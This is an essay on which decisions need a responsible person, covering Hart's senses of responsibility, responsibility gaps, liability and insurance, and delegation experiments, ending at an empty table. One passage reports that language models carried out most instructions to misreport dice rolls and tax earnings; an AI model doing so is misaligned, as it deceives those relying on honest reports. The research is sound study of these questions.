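# Which decisions need a responsible person, and how the importance of individual agency varies by task

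## Kinds of responsibility, and what it means to be responsible for a decision

Moral philosophy, law and public administration all study responsibility for decisions, including who brought an outcome about, who deserves blame or praise for it, and who has to pay for any damage. A narrower question is which decisions need a responsible person at all. Most people will accept an institution handing some decisions to a machine, a rule or a subordinate, as long as someone makes good the damage when it fails. Other decisions seem to need a particular person who judged the case and can answer for it. Proposed criteria for telling the two kinds apart include how much is at stake, whether a person's rights depend on the outcome, whether the decision calls for moral judgement, and whether it matters who performs the act. All of these criteria depend on what "responsible" means. The word has several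 meanings, and a claim that is true under one is often false under another.

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a chronic spinal condition applies for a disability benefit. The agency's software compares her form with her medical records, scores her below the threshold and issues a refusal. The letter carries the printed name of the head of the benefits department, but no official considered her claim. If she can show that the refusal was a mistake, an insurer will compensate her, and if it was correct, she has lost nothing she was entitled to. Many people would still feel that something is missing, even if the refusal was correct, but it is hard to say what.

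### The senses of "responsible"

Discussions of responsibility usually start with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished four senses of the word in the 1960s. He illustrated them with the story of a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reproduces in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors thought him sane, and so responsible for his actions. The courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property.

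Hart called the captain's duty of care for those on board role-responsibility. The term covers any sizeable duty that comes with a post or an agreed task, and Hart applied it even to two friends on a mountaineering trip, one of whom looks after the food and the other the maps. Causal responsibility means having brought something about, so the winter storms that the captain blamed could be causally responsible, as could the captain himself. Capacity-responsibility is the mental competence to understand and control what one does. Legal liability-responsibility means being open to punishment or a claim for damages, and the moral form means being open to blame.

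The refused claim involves all four of Hart's kinds of responsibility, if liability includes an insurer's duty to pay. The head of department has a duty to see that the agency assesses claims properly (role), the software's score caused the refusal (cause), the insurer pays for mistakes (liability), and every official is a competent adult (capacity). Yet nobody has judged the claim. Perhaps what is missing belongs under moral liability, since an insurer can take over a debt but hardly the blame. Hart's list does not cover what a person must have done with the claim to be fairly blamed.

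Each of Hart's four senses of responsibility can occur without the others. A night nurse has role-responsibility for a ward even when nothing happens there. A captain who suffers a stroke keeps his post and its duties until someone relieves him, though he has lost the capacity to carry them out. A toddler who knocks over a vase is responsible only in the causal sense. Causal responsibility is the easiest of the four to acquire. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to software and counts as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the programmer who set the threshold, the doctor who wrote up the records and the claimant who posted the form all helped to cause the refusal. Liability, in a broad sense, means having to bear the cost of a harm, whether or not one exercised judgement,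 made a mistake or knew about it. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving under the rule of vicarious liability, and an insurer pays because it signed a contract.

Gary Watson's article "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) divides moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. As Levy summarises it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is attributable to a person when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value, and she is accountable for it when others can fairly sanction her for it. A decision is therefore attributable to someone when it expresses their own judgement and so reflects on them. An official who grants every valid claim while privately despising the claimants shows something about himself, though he has broken no rule he could be disciplined for. Sanction without attributability also seems possible,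 as when a minister resigns over a blunder by a clerk she never met. Porter and colleagues would deny that this is moral accountability, since they hold that nobody can deserve blame for an outcome that is not attributable to them. On that view, the minister's resignation is closer to a form of political liability that comes with the office.

David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) adds a third notion, answerability, and argues that a full theory of responsibility needs all three. It also argues that the theory of T. M. Scanlon, a moral philosopher whose work shaped much of this debate, fails to distinguish attributability from answerability. People are answerable when they are open to assessment for the reasons they take to justify what they did. Shoemaker's example of attributability alone is the mother of a serial killer, who judges her son worthless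 but cannot stop caring for him. He thinks her love reveals something deep about her, but that asking her to justify it would be pointless because no judgement of hers supports it. He separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple. In one, George ignores his wife Martha's hints every year and buys her carnations, the flowers she likes least, and she is quietly disappointed in him. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. On Shoemaker's reading, Martha treats George as answerable for the carnations and holds him accountable, with sanctions, for the affairs.

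Smith (2012), in her own *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She thinks a person is responsible for something exactly when it reflects that person's evaluative judgements, so that it makes sense to ask them to justify it. In both marriage stories, she argues, George's relation to what he did is the same, and only the seriousness of the failing differs. Martha might equally have lost her temper over the carnations, and that would have changed nothing about George. This reply seems right. Smith is more cautious about the killer's mother. She suspects that the mother does see reasons in a shared history, but grants that examples cannot settle the point. Her better argument is that Shoemaker's test is too broad. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal about how a person behaves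 towards others, yet nobody calls a sufferer a coward for being unable to leave the house.

This disagreement matters less than one might expect for decisions in an office or a court. Refusing a benefit, unlike a mother's love, is the sort of act for which someone ought to have reasons, so both philosophers would look for answerability in the claimant's case and fail to find it. The three terms remain useful even if Smith is right about morality, because institutions do separate the things they describe. A ministry can discipline the head of department, which is a kind of accountability, even though nobody there can say why this woman's claim failed.

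### Substantive human responsibility

We can call a person substantively responsible for a decision when they weighed the reasons in the case, could have decided otherwise, and can answer for the result. No one is responsible in this sense for the decision to refuse the claim.

These conditions draw on an old idea, that people are responsible for their actions because they can understand the considerations that bear on an action and can control their own behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this idea to Hart and, before him, to Aristotle. Substantive human responsibility requires a person to have used those capacities in the case at hand. An official with excellent judgement who never opened the file does not meet this requirement, because they did not weigh the considerations.

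The requirement that the person could have decided otherwise resembles the control condition that Porter and colleagues set for attributability: the person could practically have chosen not to bring the outcome about, for instance because nobody was forcing them. A caseworker may read the whole file, weigh the reasons and conclude that the applicant qualifies, but she doesn't meet this requirement if the system accepts only the result that matches the score. A colleague who has full power to overrule the score but clicks through forty files an hour without reading them meets the requirement, but he hasn't weighed the reasons.

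The legal philosopher John Gardner gives the most helpful account of answering for a decision. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) takes the most basic form of responsibility to be the ability to explain oneself as a rational being. He thinks there are only two ways to do this. One can justify an act by saying that there were good enough reasons for it, or excuse it by admitting that there were not but giving good reasons for the fear, anger or confusion that led to it. Gardner contrasts both with explanations in which people treat themselves as objects, such as "the wind blew me sideways" or "a disorder made me blink". An official who tells the claimant that her score came back below the threshold is giving this last kind of explanation. It may be accurate, and may even help her to appeal, but it contains no reason on which the official acted.

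Gardner also points out that people can be responsible agents even when their justifications fail, as they often do when reasons turn out to be weaker than people thought. Substantive human responsibility therefore does not guarantee a correct decision. An official who considers a claim conscientiously can still be wrong to refuse it, and software can correctly refuse a claim that no person has reviewed.

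A signature does not meet the conditions either. The head of department is only nominally involved in the refusal, since her name is on a decision that she did not judge. Smith also holds people answerable for many omissions, because these too reflect what they take to matter. So the head of department is answerable for leaving the claims to the software and not looking at them. That does not make her answerable for finding this woman fit to work, because she made no such finding. It is harder to say how much reading, time and authority someone in a busy office needs to meet the conditions, and the answer is partly empirical.

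"Substantive responsibility" also has a different, established meaning in philosophy. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon contrasts it with responsibility as attributability, which concerns whether an action is a fitting basis for moral appraisal of the person who did it. Substantive responsibility concerns what people may have to bear, or may ask others to bear, as a result of the choices open to them. Suppose the agency sent the woman three clear reminders of a deadline and she let it pass. Whether the lapse reflects badly on her is a question of attributability, and perhaps it does not, since she may have been exhausted. Whether she must go without a month's payment is a question of substantive responsibility. On Scanlon's theory of the value of choice, the answer depends largely on how good a chance the agency gave her to avoid the loss. She could therefore be blameless and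 still have to bear it. Scanlon's term would here apply to the claimant, who lives with the outcome of her choices, whereas substantive human responsibility is something the official has or lacks.

### Delegation and the responsibility gap

Delegating means giving another person, a rule or a machine the power to decide something on one's behalf. Delegating to a person can preserve substantive human responsibility, because a subordinate can weigh the reasons and answer for the result as well as the head of department could. When someone delegates to a fixed rule or to software, nobody weighs the reasons in the individual case unless the arrangement includes a person who does.

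In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a gap in ordinary practices of responsibility. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, retells one of his examples, a system that learns to detect lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies. Its builders take great care to ensure that it almost never misses a cancer, but much less care to prevent false alarms, which can cost a healthy patient money and cause considerable distress. When the system gives a false alarm, the doctor cannot see how it reached that result, and the builders did not write the rule that produced it. Moral responsibility usually requires control and knowledge, and nobody seems to have had enough of either.

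Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to attribute and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, even if the owner wants someone to blame, because nobody seriously thinks a person should answer for the weather. Philosophers have discussed such gaps in human groups as well as in machines. In one of Philip Pettit's cases, a three-member committee will cut pay to fund a safety measure only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. If each member says no to a different question, every question passes by two votes to one and the cut goes ahead, although all three members opposed it overall. Each member voted consistently, and the employees have nobody obvious to blame.

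Johannes Himmelreich's conditions for a responsibility gap, which Da Silva finds plausible, can be applied to the benefit case. A gap exists when something with only minimal agency does an act, no one is responsible for the act, and a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. The software fits the description of a minimal agent, and a caseworker who had refused the claim would have been responsible for refusing it, so the dispute is about whether anyone is responsible for the software's refusal. There may also be more than one kind of gap. Some philosophers think that giving reasons can make up for the lack of a culprit, but Da Silva objects that an explanation does not obviously help a person who needs redress. The insurer's cheque provides redress but no explanation. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers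 the concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two, one for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and another for control that is out of line with where it ought to be. The benefit case might well be of the second kind, since the agency knows who bought the software.

People also disagree about whether responsibility gaps do harm. The idea of a gap does not quite capture what the claimant lacks, because a gap requires a harm for which it seems fitting to hold someone responsible. If the software was right to refuse her claim, there may be no such harm, even though nobody considered the claim.

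Zoë Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), is the most developed attempt to close the responsibility gap by appealing to delegation. Porter accepts that people often lack control and knowledge when a machine causes harm, but denies that this excuses them. Losing control of the details is part of delegating. For example, a manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer controls how the assistant does it. Under Porter's tracing principle, the consequences of a delegate's actions are as morally attributable to the people who chose to delegate as if they had acted themselves.

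Porter grounds the principle in three features of delegation. The person who delegates sets the task going (instigation), the delegate takes a person's place in carrying it out (substitution), and the delegate has permission to do so (authorisation). Instigation alone would not be enough, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Delegation is different, she argues, because a delegate acts in somebody's name. She finds that most systems act in the name of several parties: the user who puts the system to work, the regulators who approve it, and the engineers who set its goals and limits. In the benefit case these would be the head of department, whichever public body cleared the software, and the firm that built it.

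Attributability in Porter's sense makes it fair to appraise these people morally, but does not by itself mean they deserve blame. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the system's purpose did not justify exposing people to that risk.

Her account deals well with the excuse that "the computer did it", but it has a difficulty with knowledge. In the later paper, Porter and colleagues say attributability requires that the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, whereas the thesis treats delegation as an exception to that kind of condition. The two are consistent only if foreseeing the risk in general is enough. It may be enough for a benefits agency. An agency that knows its software wrongly refuses two claims in every hundred has foreseen the harm, even if it can't tell who will be harmed.

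The larger limitation is that tracing responsibility under Porter's principle identifies people to appraise, who a gap theorist says are missing, but does not identify anyone who judged the case. The head of department can give good, possibly excellent, reasons for adopting the software, such as that it is fast, consistent and makes fewer mistakes than tired caseworkers. Those reasons are about a decision class, a group of similar decisions for which the agency chose one arrangement. The claimant wants to know why the agency refused her, and the head of department never weighed her case.

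### Whose agency, and four test cases

A person exercises individual agency when they form and carry out a decision themselves, rather than having someone else make it for them or in their name. Discussions of automated decisions often fail to distinguish the agency of the official who decides a claim from that of the claimant, who chooses to apply, selects her evidence and can dispute the result. An automated system could support the claimant's agency with a clear form, a chance to correct the record and a simple route of appeal, even if no official took part in the decision. An official could also weigh her file carefully without ever letting her speak. A reason to give the claimant a say is therefore not by itself a reason to have an official decide, though the two may support each other.

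How much individual agency matters also varies with the task, and four cases show the range. A mail filter deletes spam and occasionally a message the recipient wanted. An agency refuses a disability benefit to a person who may have no other income. A court sentences someone to prison, which takes away years of their liberty and condemns what they did. A man writes a letter of condolence to a friend whose wife has died.

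Few people want a responsible person behind every deleted spam advertisement, but few would send anyone to prison without one. High stakes are probably not the only reason to want a person responsible. In a letter of condolence, for example, the stakes are low, since no right depends on it and nobody sues over clumsy wording. Software may well write a more graceful letter, but a grieving friend would probably still prefer a clumsy one that the sender wrote himself.

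## What liability can replace and what it cannot

How far money can replace a person who judged the case depends on what people gain by holding someone responsible. Nobody would send a widower money to make up for an impersonal letter of condolence, but money is an obvious remedy for a wrongly refused disability benefit, and an insurer who never saw the claim can pay it.

### What holding people responsible achieves

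Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, surveys philosophers' views on why we hold people responsible. Daniel Dennett thinks the threat of punishment deters wrongdoing because most people are rational enough to respond to it. Others hold that people learn to notice moral reasons partly because those around them resent or thank them for what they do. Miranda Fricker thinks the point of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, while Angela Smith sees it as a protest against the attitude behind the act. Retributivists think wrongdoers simply deserve to suffer. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* uses a shorter list of blame, compensation and apology. Five functions cover most of what the benefit claimant might want: compensation, deterrence, an explanation, blame or praise, and acknowledgement that someone wronged her.

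Compensation is the easiest to hand to a third party. The claimant's missed payments are worth the same to her whoever pays them, and an insurer may well pay faster than the official who made the mistake. Money cannot make up for some harms, such as a death, but that is just as true when the wrongdoer pays.

Liability can also deter mistakes, provided that whoever controls the risk has to pay for them. A software firm that never looks at individual claims can still test its product more thoroughly, and having to pay for mistakes gives it a reason to.

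An explanation is harder to get through liability. An insurer can settle a claim without knowing why the refusal happened, as long as it knows that the refusal was wrong and what it cost. A lawsuit might force the agency to disclose how its software works, and the risk of one might lead it to keep better records. Even then, the claimant would learn only what caused the refusal, not a person's reasons for it.

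Paying for harm does not transfer any of the blame for it. When an insurer pays for a crash that a drunk driver caused, people still blame the driver, not the insurer. Likewise, people cannot buy the credit for someone else's kindness.

Liability can only partly replace a person's acknowledgement of a wrong. An official who pays a claimant back and says that he treated her badly has acknowledged a wrong, and the payment helps to show that he means it. An insurer that pays the same sum, with a covering letter saying the payment is not an admission of fault, acknowledges very little.

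### Strict liability, vicarious liability and insurance

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard. Many courts also ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Danaher explains in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that learning machines make this difficult, because if the software does something its makers could not have expected, the victim may have nobody to sue.

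Strict liability avoids the difficulty because it does not require fault. A party that is strictly liable for an activity pays for the harm the activity causes, however careful the party was. The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risky activity should also bear its costs. Under vicarious liability, an employer who did nothing wrong may have to pay, but normally the employee must have been at fault. Applying vicarious liability to software would therefore require deciding what counts as misconduct by a program, which strict liability does not require.

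Insurance spreads the cost of claims among the many firms that pay premiums, but it doesn't settle who is liable. A social insurance fund can pay victims without anyone being liable. Danaher thinks some mixture of these arrangements could ensure that people get the compensation they need, and this seems right. None of them requires anyone to have judged the victim's case.

Whether such rules also deter harm depends on the amounts involved. Suppose a firm's system makes 100,000 decisions a year and wrongs 1 person in 1,000, at a cost of $20,000 each, so that 100 people suffer $2 million of harm in total. A safeguard costing $600,000 would halve the number of victims and prevent $1 million of that harm. A strictly liable firm that can pay in full will buy the safeguard, because its total bill falls from $2 million to $1.6 million. This works even if nobody at the firm cares about the victims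 and no court knows that the safeguard exists. Under a negligence rule, someone would have to discover that the firm could have bought the safeguard and persuade a judge that leaving it out was careless.

Now suppose the firm has only $500,000 to lose. The claims against it come to $2 million without the safeguard and $1 million with it, so it pays out $500,000 either way and has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If it doesn't buy it, its 100 victims get $5,000 each, a quarter of what they lost. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive, because an insurer that has to cover every claim in full will charge about $1 million less to a firm with the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is there, because otherwise firms pay the same premium with or without it.

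The example also assumes that every victim claims. If only half do, a solvent firm expects to pay $1 million without the safeguard and $500,000 with it, so the saving no longer covers the safeguard's $600,000 price. The firm saves money only if more than 60% of victims claim. That is a demanding condition for something like a benefit refusal, because a wrongful refusal and a correct one can look identical to the recipient. A court could raise the damages to make up for the missing claims, but only if it had some idea how many there were. Explanations therefore matter even to someone who cares only about compensation and deterrence, because people who don't know the reasons for a decision are less likely to discover that it was wrong.

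### Whether gaps in blame matter

If money can compensate and deter, perhaps it doesn't matter that nobody is to blame. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defends a version of this view, although his argument relies less on compensation than one might expect. He counts a case as a responsibility gap only if the system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone, and he points out that such gaps cannot plausibly arise from carelessness or malice. In his example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is obviously to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do.

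People often worry that gaps will remove the pressure to be careful. Königs traces that pressure to blame, damages and punishment, and argues that careless people can still face all three. The remaining gaps would involve people who took proper care, and their behaviour doesn't need correcting. He also questions the assumption that making blameless people pay is always unjust, which any defender of strict liability has to reject.

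This is a convincing argument about deterrence, at least where someone can find out who was careless. It is less convincing as a general reason not to worry, because Königs defines responsibility as being open to blame. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* objects that gaps in answerability may remain even if gaps in blame are illusory. The benefit case would leave a gap in answerability even if the agency had chosen and tested its software very carefully and nobody deserved blame.

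Königs considers one objection that goes beyond incentives. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, argues that respect for an enemy requires someone to be responsible for the decision to kill him. Königs answers that sending a message of respect matters far less than saving even one life. He adds that an army can show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and that we could change the conventions about what counts as disrespectful. He thinks the same answers work outside war.

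The point about saving lives is strong where there really is such a trade-off, but the point about monuments is weaker. A monument honours the dead as a group, whereas a family may want to know why someone killed their relative. Similarly, an annual ceremony for people refused benefits probably wouldn't make up for an agency's failure to explain the refusals.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Champagne replies to Königs on different grounds. He argues that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is, so nobody can consistently accept that gaps exist and deny that they are a problem. Königs had anticipated this argument, and answered that if "gap" already implies that something is wrong, he would deny that there are any gaps. Champagne says he would count that as progress, but it changes only the label. There would still be cases in which a machine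 does harm and nobody is to blame, and we would still need to know whether that is bad.

Champagne's more substantial argument is that nobody can take proper care with a truly autonomous machine, because nobody can foresee or limit what it will do. He compares such machines to the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cowboys who can decide to change direction. But a benefits agency can know its software's error rate without knowing whom the errors will affect, and the same may be true of these machines. Champagne grants that learning systems show reliable tendencies, and someone who knew how often the revolver hit bystanders and fired it anyway would be reckless.

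### The retribution gap

Danaher thinks the harder problem is punishment. When people are harmed, they look for a culprit who deserves to be punished. Robots will cause more harm as they do more of the world's work, even if each one is safer than a person. Robots lack the mental capacities to deserve this kind of blame, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless or grossly negligent. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

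He cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to set punishments according to how blameworthy the offender is, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. He also points to the 2008 financial crisis, after which there were widespread calls to punish individual bankers, not just to fine or dissolve their companies. Those calls suggest that many people do not accept a payment by an institution as a replacement for personal blame. They are weaker evidence about robots, because the public believed there were guilty bankers to find.

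One objection is that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping the punishment they deserve, and a retributivist should be content. Danaher accepts this. He worries that people who want a culprit may settle for a scapegoat, perhaps someone who had little control over what happened, and that the law may lose public trust if it leaves that desire unsatisfied. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Kraaijeveld's reply, challenges the desire itself by offering a debunking explanation of the intuitions behind it. Königs likewise thinks we should not cater to it.

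They may be right about the ethics, but an unjustified desire can still do damage, which is enough for Danaher's argument. That is a reason to monitor public reactions, but not much of a reason to put a person in charge of a decision, because doing so mainly to have someone to punish would come close to appointing a scapegoat in advance. Danaher is not calling for fewer robots either, and in later work he suggests that some gaps may be welcome.

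### Volunteering to take responsibility

Perhaps someone could close the gap by offering to take responsibility. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander should have to accept, as a condition of holding the post, blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command, which they called a "blank check".

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that the proposal cannot work. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she agreed to accept it, and if she was not at fault, her agreement cannot make blame appropriate, any more than people become worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. Criminal law does allow courts to convict people of strict liability offences without proof of blameworthiness. Kiener replies that these offences are usually minor, carry little stigma and place the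 costs of an activity on those who benefit most from it. Convicting a commander over a massacre has none of these features.

He thinks people can volunteer for something else, which he calls answerability. This is an obligation to explain what happened, and it may bring further obligations to apologise, find out how the victim is doing and stop the same thing happening again. Someone can take on these obligations after the harm has occurred, even if they would otherwise have had none.

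Kiener models this power on promising. A promise gives the person who receives it some control over the person who makes it, because only the recipient can release the promiser. Similarly, when someone makes himself answerable to a victim, she can insist on an explanation or decide that she doesn't want one. This gives her an active part in what follows, when otherwise an insurance company might just process her injury as a routine claim. Only people who helped to develop or use the system can make themselves answerable in this way, since an apology from an outsider might seem insulting. The offer is worth more from someone who was close to the outcome or contributed significantly to it.

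This argument is persuasive about apologies and follow-up, and it identifies something that an insurer cannot provide. It is less persuasive about explanation. The head of the benefits department could sincerely accept an obligation to explain the refusal and still have nothing to offer except the score, because accepting the obligation does not give her any reasons. She can open the file and consider the claim afresh. If she still refuses it, she will have made a decision for reasons, but only because she did the work that the agency skipped.

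Another weakness is that victims depend on someone choosing to take responsibility. Kiener accepts that the power to take responsibility voluntarily may have limited effect. In a later article, *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that AI is better described as creating an abundance of responsibility than a gap. If so, fewer cases would need a volunteer.

### What delegation does to the person who delegates

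People may also decide differently when they know a decision is their own. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results. They earned one US cent for each one they reported, two cents for each two and so on, so they could earn more by lying, up to 60 cents in total.

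In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who had to write rules for the machine, such as "if the roll is a two, report a six", about 75% asked for honest reports. The figure fell to about 50% among people who chose a set of example data to train the machine, and to about 15% among people who set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit. A second study of 801 people made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty varied with the method in almost the same way.

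The figure for the dial overstates the cheating, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and a person who moved it a single notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when the researchers measured how far the reported rolls exceeded the true ones, so the scoring can't explain the whole effect. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can benefit from a lie without having to spell it out. They had not expected honesty to drop among people who wrote explicit rules, and plausible deniability doesn't explain that drop well, since those people did have to spell out the lie.

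A third study found no clear difference between how often people asked machines to cheat and how often they asked other people. Its 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people told machines to declare 82.9% of their earnings on average, slightly less than the 85.0% they told human agents to declare.

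The agents' behaviour differed more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 95% of such instructions in the dice game and about 60% in the tax game. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to stop the models from cheating. A human subordinate is a second person who can refuse, and an organisation that replaces subordinates with software may lose that check without noticing.

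Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied selfishness instead of lying. They gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger, an arrangement economists call a dictator game because the stranger has no say. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so anyway, and they gave significantly less than the others. In a control condition, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary program to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of using a machine.

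People who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, as were those who thought it bore more of the responsibility. This fits the idea that they gave up time to feel less responsible for keeping the money. The AI contributed very little to the moral decision, and it could not have compensated anybody.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Delegating to humans, as well as to machines, can make people behave worse. In an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who could choose a human agent to give money away for them tended to pick the one who gave least. The effect seems to depend on the task and on how much the arrangement allows people to avoid saying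 what they want.

These results complicate the claim that money can take over deterrence. The people who reported their own dice rolls had a financial reason to lie, but nearly all told the truth. Strict liability could replace some of that restraint, since a firm that told its software to maximise profit could not avoid paying by saying it never asked for fraud. But liability deters only lies that have a good chance of being discovered, whereas a person who doesn't want to be a liar holds back even when nobody is checking.

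### Where attributability matters more than liability

Attributability matters more than liability when people most want what money cannot provide, such as reasons, acknowledgement of a wrong, or someone whose judgement the decision expresses. For these, they need a person who actually made the decision. If they mainly want compensation for their losses and prevention of future mistakes, a solvent or properly insured party may be enough, even if it made no judgement itself.

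A spam filter belongs to the first kind. Someone who loses an occasional message wants a better filter, or possibly a refund, and wouldn't expect a personal apology from an engineer. Even someone who missed a job offer would mostly complain about losing the job.

The disability benefit is harder to classify. Money can cover the arrears, and liability can push the agency to improve its software if enough claimants discover the software's mistakes. But liability offers nothing to a claimant who was correctly refused. The only thing on the list she could still want is an explanation, which would help her decide whether to appeal and what to do if she can't. Her need for an explanation is a good reason to have someone answerable for refusals, but a much weaker reason to have an official consider every claim the software would grant.

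A prison sentence needs to be attributable to a person more than a refusal of benefits does. The state can compensate someone for a wrongful conviction, though inadequately. But sentencing a defendant also means blaming them, and a compensation fund cannot replace a person who has judged that the defendant deserves the blame.

With the letter of condolence, there is usually no loss to compensate and nothing to deter. The letter is valuable because it acknowledges the friend's grief and because that acknowledgement comes from the man who signed it. If he had software write it and gave it no thought, no payment from him or anyone else would replace his acknowledgement.

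## High stakes and irreversible harm

The letter of condolence seems to need a particular person even though little depends on it. The reason people more often give for wanting a human to decide is that a great deal depends on the decision. Many who happily let software delete their spam would say it should never decide who lives or dies, simply because a mistake would be so terrible.

### The argument from stakes

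The conclusion that people should make the gravest decisions follows from two premises. The first is that the worse a mistake would be, the more care we should take to avoid it. The second is that taking the most care means having a person decide.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is weak because it depends on who makes fewer or less serious mistakes, which varies by task. Someone whose only aim is to avoid a disaster should choose the most reliable decider, which isn't necessarily a person.

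Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, this system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and hit a cargo plane, which was descending on its own system's instructions. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow the system when a controller contradicts it. Regulators thus gave human judgement less weight in a decision on which hundreds of lives can depend.

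Higher stakes can strengthen the case for using a machine. Suppose a person decides wrongly in 3% of cases and a machine in 2%. If each mistake costs $1,000, using the person costs an extra $10 per case on average, which may be a reasonable price for having someone to answer for the result. If each mistake costs $1 million, the extra cost is $10,000. The person is then the better choice only if having someone responsible also becomes more valuable as the stakes rise, which may be true but needs separate justification.

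A better defence of the second premise is that reliability is hard to measure when grave decisions are rare. Engineers know how often a mail filter fails because it handles millions of messages, but they have no comparable record for nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

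But people also misread unusual situations. In July 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. They believed a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. Petrov's case is still a good reason to keep a person involved where software may encounter conditions its designers never tested. That reason is about accuracy, so it would apply even if Petrov could never have been blamed for anything.

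### What "high stakes" combines

A decision can be high-stakes because the possible harm is large, irreversible, or impossible to compensate for, or because one mistake would affect many people at once. These features often occur together, but they support different conclusions.

A larger potential harm is a reason for more caution, such as more testing, wider safety margins or a second opinion. But size alone does not require a decision to be attributable to anyone. If a software fault costs a bank $50 million, for example, the bank may want only a solvent supplier and a working replacement.

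Mistakes in irreversible decisions can't be corrected later. A court cannot give back the years someone spent wrongly imprisoned, even if it releases them. This is a reason to wait, gather more evidence, or choose an option that can be reversed. A benefits agency could keep paying a claimant until she has had time to appeal, and a fixed rule may ensure this delay more reliably than a busy official would. Hospital software that can only postpone an operation needs less checking than software that can order an amputation. Waiting can also be irreversible, as it would be for a ship's crew with a missile approaching, and the cautious choice may then be to give the decision to whoever can make it correctly in the seconds available.

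When a harm cannot be compensated, there is some reason to want the decision to be attributable to a person, not just for someone to be liable for it. After a death, an explanation and an acknowledgement of the wrong are a larger part of what anyone can still offer the relatives, and holding someone liable is a poor way to get either.

Vaccines occasionally kill people, and the timing of traffic lights probably does too, yet few of us think a particular person should have considered each victim beforehand. Such consideration seems to matter more when the decision is about the person harmed, as when a judge sentences a defendant or a soldier shoots an enemy. An airliner's collision-avoidance system does not decide who should die, even when it fails.

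### Errors that strike many cases at once

Some risks come from how mistakes are connected. Suppose officials at an agency decide 1,000 disability claims independently, and each official is wrong 3% of the time. They will make about 30 mistakes, and will make more than 45 in only about one of every 300 batches of this size.

Now suppose the agency uses one piece of software for all the claims. In each batch, it has a 2% chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. It averages 20 errors per batch, fewer than the officials' 30, but 49 batches out of 50, on average, have no errors, and in the other one all 1,000 claimants get the wrong decision.

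Dividing the claims among ten systems that fail independently would leave the average unchanged but make a disaster much rarer.

| Arrangement for 1,000 claims | Average errors | Chance of more than 45 errors | Chance of 300 or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
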